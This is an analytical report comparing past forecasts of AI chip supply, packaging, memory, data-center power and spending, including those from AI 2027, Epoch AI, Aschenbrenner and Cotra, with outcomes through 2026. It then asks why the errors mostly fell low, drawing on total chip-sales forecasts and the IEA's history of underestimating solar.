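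The study added up forecasts from grid operators and utilities that cover 77% of the US power sector, using the lowest version when there were several. These implied 57 GW of new data-center demand from 2025 to 2030. It then estimated the power needed per AI chip, including cooling and other equipment, at a little over 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030.

The study's chip-supply estimate started with 3.85 million data-center GPUs shipped in 2023. It assumed growth of 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year through 2028 and 7.6% a year after that, an average of 10.7% a year. Total production from 2025 to 2030 would be about 39 million chips, enough for 63 GW. US data centers would need 90% of the world's new chips, but the study put the US share of demand below half.

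London Economics assumed growth of 15% a year between 2023 and 2025, which was far too low. Nvidia's accelerator shipments grew by about 65% a year over that period, even counting only its Blackwell chips in 2025. The assumption came from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, but AI chips were only a small part of that industry's output and could grow by taking production capacity from other products.

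The study overstated the power that the 2023 chips needed by a factor of about 2.5, because most of the 3.85 million GPUs were cheaper cards that use much less than 1,500 watts. By 2025, the year the study came out, its underestimate of growth had outweighed this error. Its figures imply that the chips made that year would need 7.7 GW. Epoch AI's estimates imply that accelerators delivered in 2025 had a rated power of about 6.7 GW, or 13.4 GW with the rest of the facility, which is 1.7 times the study's figure.

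The next table shows the same calculation from this higher starting point. The 70% growth rate is how much the rated power of delivered accelerators grew between 2024 and 2025.

| Chip deliveries after 2025 | World supply, 2025–2030 | Share needed for 57 GW in the US |
|---|---|---|
| As London Economics calculated | 63 GW | 90% |
| No growth from the actual 2025 level | 80 GW | 71% |
| London Economics' growth from the actual 2025 level | 110 GW | 52% |
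| 70% growth a year | 440 GW | 13% |

Chip makers could supply the forecast US data centers even if they never increased production after 2025, as long as the US received 71% of the chips. That share is realistic, because Epoch AI estimates that the US has received about that much since 2022. The last row shows how much the answer depends on the growth rate. It isn't a prediction, because memory, power or money would probably limit growth well before 440 GW.

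Chips and servers rarely all run at their rated power, which helps London Economics' argument, because 57 GW of actual demand would require more than 57 GW of equipment. If peak demand were two-thirds of rated power, as at PG&E's data centers, the US would need equipment rated at about 85 GW. That would be more than the world's supply with no growth in chip production, 77% of it at the study's own growth rates, and only 19% at 70% growth. The argument could therefore still hold if chip production nearly stopped growing after 2025, but production has kept rising in 2026.

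US load forecasts may well be too high because of duplicate requests, utilities' incentives and slow deliveries of power equipment, and those arguments don't depend on chip supply. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) estimates from market analysts' reports that utilities have overstated data-center growth by roughly 25 GW. Utilities expect 166 GW of additional peak demand by 2030, about 55% of it (91 GW) from data centers. If Grid Strategies is right, about 66 GW of that data-center demand will materialize, an error ratio of 0.73. That would still be more than the 57 GW that London Economics considered impossible, although London Economics' total left out almost a quarter of the country.

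## How did forecasts of the world's total AI computing capacity fare?

The best-known forecast of the world's total AI computing capacity was close for 2025 and is probably too low for 2026. The forecast was for 18 million H100e to be installed by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had delivered about 20 million by then. AI researchers make most of these forecasts to estimate how much computing future AI systems could use. Each forecast combines estimates of packaging, memory, chip speed and sometimes power into one total, so errors in those estimates can add up or cancel out.

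### How the AI 2027 forecast works

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop through 2027. Its figures for computing capacity come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projected that computing power per unit of chip area would grow 1.35-fold a year and the total area of AI chips produced would grow 1.65-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives growth in computing capacity of about 2.25-fold a year.

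The first rate continued a trend that Epoch AI had measured, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected a Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 and to use 2.4 times as much silicon, so speed per unit of silicon area would rise 2.5-fold in three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

The second rate depended on the scarcest inputs, which Dean took to be packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity about 2.5-fold in 2024 but had announced growth of only 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat that plan and double its capacity every year. New packages would also be harder to make, with lower yields and more changes to production lines, so Dean divided by 1.2:

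2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.65

Dean calculated memory supply the same way. SK Hynix projected that demand would grow 1.6-fold a year, and Dean again assumed that output would double, then divided by 1.2 because taller stacks are harder to make. Dean left out logic wafers because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023, and thought wafers would start to limit growth only after 2027.

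At these rates, production would grow from 5 million H100e in 2024 to 11 million in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. After subtracting some old chips, Dean forecast that the installed base would grow from an estimated 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

### Two definitions of an H100-equivalent

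Dean and Epoch AI define an H100-equivalent differently. Dean uses total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Epoch AI compares chips only by their operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Most chips do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so the two definitions usually give the same result. Both sources treat a B200 as about 2.5 H100s.

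Differences in coverage matter more. Dean assumed that about 2 million H100e existed before 2023, while Epoch AI's incomplete early data show only 0.28 million. That difference of 1.7 million is nearly as large as the gap between their totals for the end of 2024 (8.5 million and 6.7 million). Their figures for production in 2024 are almost the same (5 million and 5.1 million).

### Scores for 2024, 2025 and 2026

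The table compares Dean's figures with Epoch AI's estimates. The mid-2026 forecast assumes steady growth during the year. The end-of-2026 outcome assumes that the installed base grows 2.6-fold this year, the latest annual rate Epoch AI has reported. Dean wrote in April 2025, so the first and sixth rows are estimates of the recent past.

| Quantity | Dean | Epoch AI's data | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
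| Installed base, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million | 0.8 |
| Production or deliveries in 2025 | 11 million H100e | about 13.5 million | 1.2 |
| Installed base, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million | 1.1 |
| Installed base, mid-2026 | 27 million H100e | about 32 million | 1.2 |
| Installed base, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | perhaps 52 million | 1.3 |
| Facility power, end of 2024 | 9 GW | 11–13 GW | 1.2–1.5 |
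| Facility power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | 24–30 GW | 1.6–2.0 |

The error for the end of 2025 is smaller than the uncertainty in the data. It also depends on whether Dean's "available" computing power includes chips that companies had received but not yet switched on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12–16 million H100e were in operation. Compared with that estimate, the forecast was too high, with an error ratio of 0.7–0.9.

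Deliveries grew 2.7-fold in 2025, while Dean forecast 2.2-fold. Dean's allowance for manufacturing difficulty could explain the whole difference. TSMC's average packaging capacity roughly doubled that year, as Dean expected. Doubling capacity while computing power per unit of area grows 1.35-fold gives 2.7-fold growth. The exact match is partly luck, since each of these numbers is uncertain. But TSMC now loses few packages to defects, so a large allowance for them looks unnecessary.

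The forecast of 40 million H100e by the end of 2026 is probably too low. Chip designers delivered about 12 million H100e in the first half of the year, so deliveries would have to fall by a third, to 8 million, in the second half for the forecast to be right. Yet Epoch AI found that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters. An error ratio of 1.3 over 1.7 years gives an annualized error of about 1.17. Part of the gap may arise because Dean's figures subtract about 5 million H100e for retired chips by the end of 2026, while Epoch AI subtracts none.

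Dean's forecasts for individual companies were less accurate than the forecast of the total. They imply that Google would own about 4.0 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Meta about 2.7 million, while Epoch AI estimates roughly 5 million and 2.3 million. Dean forecast that the leading AI company would use about 1.6 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million.

These scores are not fully independent of the forecast, because Dean used Epoch AI's trend for chip efficiency and gave feedback on its May 2026 analysis. But Epoch AI's totals are based mainly on Nvidia's own figures.

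### Power and spending in AI 2027

Dean's power forecast was much further off than the chip forecast, mainly because Dean assumed each chip needed too little electricity. Dean's figures for the end of 2025 work out to 750 watts per H100e for the whole data center. Epoch AI's estimates imply a rated draw of about 600 watts per H100e for the chips alone, and 1,200–1,500 watts with servers, networking and cooling. Dean put an H100's peak use in a data center at 1,000 watts, while an Epoch AI study from the year before put it at 1,700 watts.

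The forecast looks more accurate if it covers only the chips that were running. Assuming a six-month installation lag, 12 million H100e were running, and at 1,200 watts each they would need about 14 GW, close to Dean's forecast of 15 GW. Dean forecast 29 GW for the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI (2026), AI computing was already using power comparable to New York State's peak demand by the middle of that year. That peak is about 31 GW.

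Dean also expected spending on AI data centers to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, so spending may be about a year ahead of the forecast. Spending seems to have exceeded the forecast by more than chip deliveries did, which would mean computing power cost more than Dean assumed. However, the two spending figures may not cover exactly the same things.

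### The forecasters' own grades

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, graded its forecasts for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that compute growth was mostly on pace, although quantitative measures overall were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress expected to take 12 months would take about 18.

The overall grade depends on how much weight computing gets. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing, and averaging all 15 equally gives a pace of 75%. The group preferred to average within each category first because it considered computing less central to AI progress than the other categories. This lowered the result to 58–66%. The method is sensible for grading the scenario, but it makes the 65% figure a poor guide to the accuracy of the chip forecast.

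The world's total computing capacity grew about as expected, but the size of the largest training run may not have. The AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group was very unsure of this because companies reveal so little about training.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study of limits to 2030

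Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) studied how large a training run could be in 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it. It concluded that available power would probably be the first limit, followed by the supply of chips. Its main results are for 2030, but we can already compare some of the growth rates behind them with what happened.

The study expected GPU production to grow by 30–100% a year, in line with packaging and memory. TSMC's packaging capacity has since grown at close to the top of that range. Growth of 65% a year, the middle of the range, would have taken capacity from the study's starting point of 33,000–35,000 wafers a month to about 93,000 at the end of 2026. The likely figure is 130,000, which gives an error ratio of 1.4.

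The result for GPUs depends on the unit. Nvidia's accelerator shipments grew by at least 65% a year between 2023 and 2025, in the middle of the projected range. But the study projected the number of processor dies, and by that count shipments grew by more than 130% a year, above the range.

In the study's median projection, developers could devote 100 million H100e to a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20–400 million. Epoch AI assumed that one company would own 10–40% of the world's chips and use about 80% of them for training, so the median implies a world total of roughly 300 million to 1.2 billion H100e. To reach that total by the end of 2030, the installed base would have to grow 1.7- to 2.3-fold a year from the end of 2025, which is slower than it has grown recently.

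The power forecast looks the most cautious. The study started with 40 GW of US data-center capacity, of which AI used about 3 GW at the end of 2023. It assumed that total capacity would grow 15% a year to 90 GW in 2030 and that other computing would need 60 GW. That left 30 GW for AI, a tenfold increase, or about 47% a year. Because the AI figure was the difference between two larger numbers, small errors in either would change it a lot. If total capacity grew 17% a year instead, about 40 GW would be left for AI.

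The study's projected path implies about 6.5 GW of US AI capacity at the end of 2025. Running every accelerator delivered by then would take 24–30 GW worldwide, including 17–22 GW in the US if 72% of them were there. Assuming a six-month installation lag and a US share of only half lowers the US figure to about 8 GW. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 1.2 to more than 3, depending on these assumptions.

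A later Epoch AI study, written with EPRI, used a US baseline of 5 GW and assumed that the US had half of the world's AI capacity. Against that baseline, the 2024 study's path would have looked about right in mid-2025. The low baseline is plausible if most of the chips in use had been delivered by the end of 2024. But Epoch AI's 2024 forecast can look accurate or badly wrong depending on which of its later estimates we use.

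### Aschenbrenner's clusters and spending

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could match human researchers by 2027, and he extrapolated recent growth in computing to 2030. He called his figures rough, and most are powers of ten. For example, he projected that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years.

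| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster, 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1.0 |
| Largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100e | about 1 million if the trend held | about 1 |
| AI investment, 2024 | $150 billion | about $230 billion | 1.5 |
| AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year | up to 2 |
| Accelerators shipped, 2024 | 5–10 million H100e | 5.1 million H100e | 0.5–1.0 |
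| Accelerators shipped, 2026 | tens of millions of H100e | perhaps 32 million H100e | too vague to score |

Aschenbrenner's forecast for the largest AI cluster has been the most accurate. Epoch AI found that xAI's Colossus 1 had the computing capacity of 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in September 2024 and that the largest data center in June 2025 had 300,000. The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, close to the 3.2-fold a year implied by Aschenbrenner's forecast of tenfold growth every two years. At the measured rate, it would have reached 1 million H100e around the middle of 2026. The 2024 result is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because Colossus 1 opened only three months after his essay came out.

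The essay's investment forecast was one of the larger errors by the measure used here, although scorecards of the essay tend to treat it as a clear success because spending exceeded the forecast. If spending reaches $1 trillion in 2026, the annualized error will be about 1.3, similar to the errors of the 2023 market forecasts. The 2024 outcome is Dean's estimate of worldwide spending on AI infrastructure, which may include items that Aschenbrenner left out.

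Aschenbrenner underestimated investment in 2024 but was right or too high about the number of chips. His forecasts imply $15,000–30,000 of investment per H100e, while the actual figures imply about $45,000. At that actual cost, the investment he forecast would have paid for only 3.3 million H100e. He underestimated both total investment and investment per chip, and these errors partly canceled in his forecast of the number of chips.

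Some spending projections were too low, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. These companies also buy equipment unrelated to AI, so their total spending grows more steadily than AI investment does.

### Cotra's assumptions from 2020

The oldest of these forecasts is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, often called *Biological Anchors*. Cotra wanted to know when companies could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. The report assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and double in cost every two years after that. It didn't forecast the number of chips in the world.

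Cotra's price assumption, that each dollar buys 1.32 times as much computing every year, was accurate. Epoch AI puts the historical improvement for AI chips at about 30% a year, though its 2024 study used a higher rate of 41%, which is a doubling every two years. Over five years, Cotra's assumption gives a fourfold improvement, and the two estimates give 3.7-fold and 5.7-fold. The estimated annual growth factors are 0.98 and 1.07 times the one Cotra assumed.

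Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run is harder to check because companies don't publish what their models cost. Dean estimated that OpenAI rented an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024 for $5.4 billion, or about $21,600 each for the year, and used about 100,000 H100s for four months on its largest training run. At that price, the run would have cost roughly $720 million. If nobody trained a much larger model in 2025, as the AI Futures Project believes, Cotra's figure was somewhat too high but the right order of magnitude.

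Cotra assumed that the cost of the largest training run would rise by about 41% a year after 2025, which may be too low. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But a company can triple its total spending without tripling the cost of its largest training run, and in 2025 much of the extra computing seems to have gone to other uses.

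### Why some totals came out close

The least accurate forecasts of parts date from 2023, before analysts had seen how quickly suppliers could expand. Dean wrote in April 2025, only eight months before the end of that year, and almost any reasonable method would have worked over that period. Using TSMC's announced packaging growth of 1.6-fold in Dean's model would have given an installed base of about 16 million H100e at the end of 2025. Repeating the previous year's 3.6-fold growth from Epoch AI's starting point would have given about 24 million. Both are within about 25% of the outcome.

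Forecasts of single components made in the same months as Dean's forecast of the world total were about as accurate. SemiMedia's January 2025 forecast of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 has an annualized error of 1.1–1.2, similar to Dean's for the world total at that date. Forecasts of totals therefore lose most of their apparent advantage when they are compared with component forecasts made at about the same time.

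Some errors also offset each other. Dean's estimate for the end of 2024 was 1.8 million H100e higher than Epoch AI's, while the forecast for 2025 production was about 2.5 million too low. Had Dean started from Epoch AI's total, the forecast for the end of 2025 would have been about 16 million, with an error ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.1. In the longer forecast, doubling packaging capacity every year would have brought TSMC to about 150,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, which is probably more than it will have, but the allowance for manufacturing difficulty more than offset the excess.

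Dean's method still had strengths. It counted chips and wafers instead of dollars, so higher prices could not distort the chip forecast. Dean also assumed that suppliers' announced growth rates were too low, which was correct for packaging. Epoch AI's 2024 study included the same announced rates in its range, and the outcome was near the top of that range. This is only one comparison, and Dean had eight more months of evidence.

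The installed base is also easier to forecast than production over short horizons, because it includes chips that already exist. Dean's forecast for 2025 was about 20% too low on production but only 10% too low on the installed base, since nearly half of the predicted 18 million H100e was already in place. This helps less for 2027, when Dean expected 60 million of the 100 million H100e to be new, so an error in that year's production would carry over much more fully into the total.

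## Do the errors lean one way, and why?

Most forecasts of AI chips, packaging and memory that looked more than a year ahead were too low. Requests for grid connections and forecasts for redesigned racks were mostly too high, and construction schedules were mostly too optimistic. But nearly all the low forecasts missed the same boom after ChatGPT's release, so they are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent errors would be.

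### Errors by type and horizon

| Subject | Horizon, years | Error ratios | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator sales | under 1 | 0.9–1.4 | too low |
| Accelerator sales | 1.4–3 | 1.2–2.4 | too low |
| Packaging capacity | up to 1 | 0.9–1.1 | neither |
| Packaging capacity | 1.2–2.6 | 0.8–2.8 | mostly too low |
| Memory revenue | 1–2 | 1.1–1.4 | too low |
| World AI computing capacity | 0.7–1.7 | 1.1–1.3 | too low |
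| Data-center electricity, forecasts since 2024 | 0.7–3 | 0.9–1.4 | neither |
| Power approved for large customers | varies | 0.4–0.7 | too high |
| Redesigned racks | about 1 | below 0.6–1.0 | too high |

About 20 of the scored forecasts looked more than a year ahead at chips, packaging or memory, and roughly 17 of them were too low. Longer forecasts have more time to go wrong, but that doesn't explain why most of these were wrong in the same direction.

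Some of the evidence doesn't fit the pattern. In late 2024, Money DJ and Wccftech expected TSMC to have more packaging capacity at the end of 2025 than it probably did. Early sales of the H100 and AMD's MI300X beat expectations, so people don't overestimate every new product.

Most of the figures that proved too low are forecasts, while most of those that proved too high are requests or plans. A developer that asks for 100 MW is reserving the most it might need, so using only 50 MW isn't the same kind of mistake as underestimating a market by half. Only two of the high figures, the rack forecast and ERCOT's forecast of data-center demand, were attempts to predict the outcome, and the data aren't good enough to score ERCOT's precisely.

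People seem to underestimate how large the total will become and expect particular developments too soon. Bajarin found both errors in forecasts of how companies would use AI. Spending on generative AI is running ahead of a 2023 forecast, but technology chiefs in one survey were far too optimistic when they expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024. In later surveys, 30% of companies had AI in production in 2024 and 39% in 2025.

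State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, also attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this wrong a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. Only three of its eight hardware predictions up to 2024 were fully right, but the sample is small and several of the misses were about mergers and share prices rather than production.

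### Possible causes

Forecasters who relied on suppliers' plans also adopted the suppliers' caution. TSMC's 2024 plan to expand packaging by 60% a year had an annualized error of 1.35, and anyone who extended it made the same mistake. But suppliers' caution doesn't seem to be the main reason forecasts were too low, because paying less attention to suppliers didn't always produce higher forecasts. Gartner's August 2023 forecast for 2024 would have been higher, and closer to the outcome, if it had reflected Nvidia's reported production plan.

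Other forecasters expected a slump because the chip industry has had many. Deloitte's *2024 semiconductor industry outlook* repeated the firm's prediction that sales of chips for generative AI would exceed $50 billion in 2024, but warned that quarterly growth could flatten or reverse. Nvidia's compute revenue alone was about twice the $50 billion. Expecting a slump could explain the 2024 memory model, which showed sales leveling off, but not the June 2023 accelerator model, which assumed steady growth and was still far too low.

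Bajarin thinks the forecasts were too low because they defined the market too narrowly and left out the chips needed to run AI models. Forecasters may have underestimated networking for a similar reason. A June 2023 forecast put 2027 sales of network switches for AI at $8.5 billion, and 11 months later the forecast had risen to $15.2 billion. If narrow definitions were the main problem, broader forecasts should have been more accurate. But Gartner's forecast included chips for phones and was still too low. Packaging forecasts were also too low, even though TSMC's capacity doesn't depend on whether customers use the chips to train models or run them.

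Forecasters may also have missed how companies respond to shortages. Scarcity raises prices, which gives suppliers the money and a reason to expand. This explanation fits packaging, because TSMC can get new machines within nine months, but not the quantity of memory, because new memory factories take years to build. SEMI (2026), the chip-equipment industry's association, forecast in July that equipment sales would rise only 23.2% this year. A forecaster who ignores how suppliers respond to shortages will soon be wrong about revenue, but may be right about the amount of memory for several years.

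Most accelerator forecasts assumed compound growth but at too low a rate, so their errors don't fit another common explanation, that people imagine growth as a straight line. That doesn't explain some packaging forecasts either, because they fell below a straight line. TSMC could package about 37,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, so Commercial Times' forecast of 70,000 for the end of 2025 meant adding 33,000. Adding the same number again would have given 103,000 in 2026, but the newspaper forecast 90,000, evidently because its sources expected the expansion to slow.

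Developers have an incentive to request more power than they need, which helps explain the high figures for grid connections. Consistent with this, AEP Ohio's queue shrank by more than half once reserving power became expensive. But this incentive can't explain why analysts expected too many GB200 racks, since analysts weren't competing for a place in a queue. Forecasts may also be too optimistic because racks and data centers need many parts to be ready at once, so one late part can delay everything. If so, forecasts for chips that work in existing servers should overshoot by less. The H100 and MI300X fit this pattern, but two products are too few to establish it.

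Suppliers' cautious plans best explain the packaging errors, and an expected slump best explains the memory errors. Neither explains the errors in the 2023 accelerator forecasts well. Those forecasters probably just failed to foresee how much companies would spend on AI, and they could hardly have foreseen it from the sales data available that summer.

### Forecasts of total chip sales

Before the AI boom dominated the chip market, forecasts of total sales had no obvious bias. The market shrank 8.2% in 2023, while forecasts made that winter ranged from declines of 3.6% to 22%, according to *SI predicts 2024 growth of 18%*.

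Semiconductor sales grew about 20% in 2024, to $630.5 billion. In November 2023, the research firm IDC had predicted $633 billion (I-Connect007, *Semiconductor Market to Grow 20.2% in 2024 to $633 Billion*, 2023). The January 2024 model in Bajarin's archive was 2.3% too high. Other firms' forecasts were less accurate, and some firms revised theirs in the wrong direction during the year. After seeing first-quarter sales, Future Horizons cut its growth forecast from 16% to 4.9%, and Semiconductor Intelligence cut its own from 18% to 11% (SemiWiki, 2024).

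The errors became more one-sided in 2025. Sales were 10.8% above the January 2024 model's forecast. In the middle of 2025, WSTS (2025), the industry's statistics body, predicted sales of $700.9 billion for the year, and actual sales were still 13.5% higher. *Semiconductor Intelligence forecasts 30% semi growth this year* (Manners, 2026) reports that IDC won Semiconductor Intelligence's virtual award for the best forecast published around the start of 2025. IDC had predicted 15% growth, and the market grew 25.6%.

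Manners also relays the firm's claim that nobody had predicted growth that high. But at least one other research firm, TECHCET, forecast 27% growth for 2025 before 2024 was over, according to Semiconductor Digest. That forecast may have come out before the contest's window opened.

Forecasts of 2026 chip sales were far too low. In late 2025, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches 1T in 2026* predicted $975 billion. WSTS now expects $1.803 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元* (2026), which would give an error ratio of 1.85. The forecasts Manners listed in February ranged from 9.5% to 30% growth, and all would be too low by a factor of 1.7 or more. IDC (2025) predicted a trillion-dollar market by 2028 and called that almost two years ahead of the consensus, but sales for 2026 had already passed $1 trillion by August, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand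 Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026).

Memory accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the error in the total. WSTS expected memory sales to grow by a little over 30% in 2026, which would have brought them to about $300 billion. It now expects $1.02 trillion, and most of the difference comes from higher prices rather than more memory.

Total chip sales used to be easier to predict because AI was a small part of them. Nvidia's compute revenue rose by about $28 billion in fiscal 2024, an increase equal to about 5% of the chip market, so an analyst could miss most of it and still be close on the total. Gartner (2026) estimates that AI data centers will account for 36.5% of chip revenue this year. The low forecasts of total sales since 2025 are therefore mostly another result of the AI boom. Earlier forecasts of total sales suggest that chip analysts don't always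 forecast too low.

### The long underestimation of solar power

The IEA underestimated solar power for about two decades. In 2006 it expected solar panels to generate 34 TWh in 2015, and they generated 253 TWh, according to Shell (2016). The error ratio is 7.4 over nine years, or 1.25 a year, about the same as for the multi-year accelerator forecasts. The agency's forecast of total electricity, however, was within 2% of the outcome. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer studied every edition of the agency's main outlook from 1993 to 2022, and write in pv magazine that its forecasts of total energy demand were largely accurate but those for solar were far too low.

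Errors in forecast growth rates compound into much larger errors in capacity. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, reports that the IEA predicted solar growth of 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010, while actual growth averaged 38%. Over ten years, 19% annual growth multiplies capacity by 5.7 and 38% multiplies it by 25. Greenpeace campaigned for renewable energy, yet its forecasts were also too low, so hostility to solar can't be the whole explanation.

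The IEA repeatedly raised its figure for current solar installations, then assumed they would stay at the new level, according to Koomey in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Its five-year forecasts for all renewables were similar. After companies built a record 153 GW in 2015, the agency expected 148 GW in 2016, 134 GW in 2017 and 131 GW in 2018, according to Evans (2016) in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*.

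Koomey thinks the agency treated government policy as the main cause of growth and neglected falling costs. The price of solar panels has fallen 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production, so panels would keep getting cheaper even if annual sales stayed flat. Koomey also suspects that the agency's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could take.

In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, the IEA defended its cautious solar forecasts. The world had added 97 GW of solar in 2017, and annual additions had been growing 27% a year. At that pace, annual additions would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the capacity of all power technologies built in 2015. The policy goals of the US, the EU, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year. The IEA concluded that without more government support, the market might shrink.

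Over eight years, extending the trend would have predicted solar installations much better than the agency's reasoning did. Growth of 27% a year from 97 GW gives about 656 GW in 2025. Estimates of actual installations that year range from 605 GW in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) to about 690 GW in IEA-PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026). These estimates differ by 14%, so even counts of solar panels are uncertain.

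The same trend gives 834 GW for 2026, which is far too high. The IEA now expects 547 GW, which would be the first decline in over a decade, according to Øvrebø (2026), *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from its August forecast of 649 GW. Its analysts wrote that this year's forecasts "turn out to have been too optimistic", according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

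China caused most of the drop. In June 2025 it stopped paying new solar farms fixed prices and made them compete in auctions. Midday electricity prices collapsed in provinces with a lot of solar power, and developers postponed projects that would no longer earn enough. Researchers had long expected a slowdown like this. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that earlier studies generally assumed solar growth would slow because sunshine is intermittent and electricity is difficult to store. The limit was real, but those studies expected it to matter years too early.

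Some people who rejected the low forecasts overestimated solar's growth instead. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated that if solar kept growing 42.5% a year, it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027, but cautioned that this was only an extrapolation. In 2025 solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity, and a much smaller share of its energy. Lopez and colleagues expected the annual solar market to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030, but the IEA now expects 632 GW in 2030 and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW.

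Solar panels and accelerators are both factory products whose sales grew quickly from a small base, and official or company plans predicted that growth poorly. Starting figures also went out of date quickly for both. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) found that most of the climate scenarios it examined had less solar and wind capacity in 2020 than the world had built by then, and some had less in 2040 than exists today. Much of Omdia's error for Nvidia and Micron's error for HBM also came from the starting figure.

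An important difference is that solar grew as panels became cheaper, while companies bought more accelerators even as they paid more for each one. At least on packaging, forecasters of AI hardware also corrected their mistake much sooner than the IEA did.

### How many surprises were there?

Seventeen of the 20 forecasts were too low, but they are weaker evidence of bias than the count suggests because the forecasts aren't independent. Anyone who failed to foresee the demand that followed ChatGPT was likely to underestimate accelerators, packaging and memory together. If the forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, 17 or more of the 20 would be too low by chance about once in 800 tries.

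A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n errors have an average correlation of r with one another, they contain about as much information about the average error as this many independent errors:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 20 forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the forecasts provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to 4.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI hardware forecasts, but it is probably high. Collecting more forecasts of the same boom wouldn't help much, because with a correlation of 0.5, no number of forecasts provides more evidence than two independent ones. Two independent forecasts would both be too low a quarter of the time by chance alone.

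The best reply to this objection is that forecasters kept predicting too little growth after they had seen the surge. In February 2024 analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to exceed $90 billion in the fiscal year that had just begun, according to Taipei Times (2024). Revenue reached about $130 billion. Most forecasts of packaging capacity for the end of 2026 were also too low, including one from August 2025. The forecasts of this year's chip sales, three years into the boom, were too low as well.

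These repeated errors could mean that forecasters adjust too slowly. If so, current forecasts are probably too low as well. Or the errors could come from several separate surprises, such as the rush to train models in 2023 and the jump in memory prices in 2026. Bajarin blames the later errors on AI agents, which need far more computing than analysts expected. If the surprises were separate, the next one could just as easily be a fall in demand.

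A downturn would help distinguish these explanations, but AI hardware hasn't had one since 2022. In other cases, the errors changed direction when growth did. Forecasters overestimated data-center electricity use when efficiency improved unexpectedly, then underestimated it when the improvement slowed. Solar forecasts were too low for almost two decades and too high in the first year the market shrank. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the direction of the errors depends more on what surprises forecasters than on any permanent caution.

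The high figures are correlated too. The GB200 and Rubin racks come from one company and have similar cooling and power requirements. Most of the evidence on unused grid connections comes from Texas, where few of the older sites were built for AI. Neither group provides many independent tests.

### Who keeps the score

Firms that sell forecasts also write many of the reviews of past ones. Bajarin's firm sells research on AI chips, and its retrospective promotes its current reports. The firm concludes that early forecasts were too low and suggests that today's might be too. That may be right, but it also makes the firm's much higher new forecasts look more credible. The retrospective does cover some forecasts that were too high, such as those of how quickly companies would adopt AI.

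Semiconductor Intelligence judges a forecasting contest and also publishes forecasts, although it gave the 2025 award to IDC. State of AI Report gives a reason for every grade it assigns itself and tells readers to be suspicious of its partial successes. Two of its ten predictions for 2025 were fully right, a score of 20%, but counting its five partial successes as half right raises the score to 45%.

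Selection can also make forecasters look less accurate than they are. The IEA's solar forecasts became famous because they were so wrong, while its accurate forecasts of total electricity attracted much less attention. A fairer test would score every forecast that a fixed group of firms published in a given year. Nobody has published such a test for AI hardware.

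## What range for 2030 follows from the past errors?

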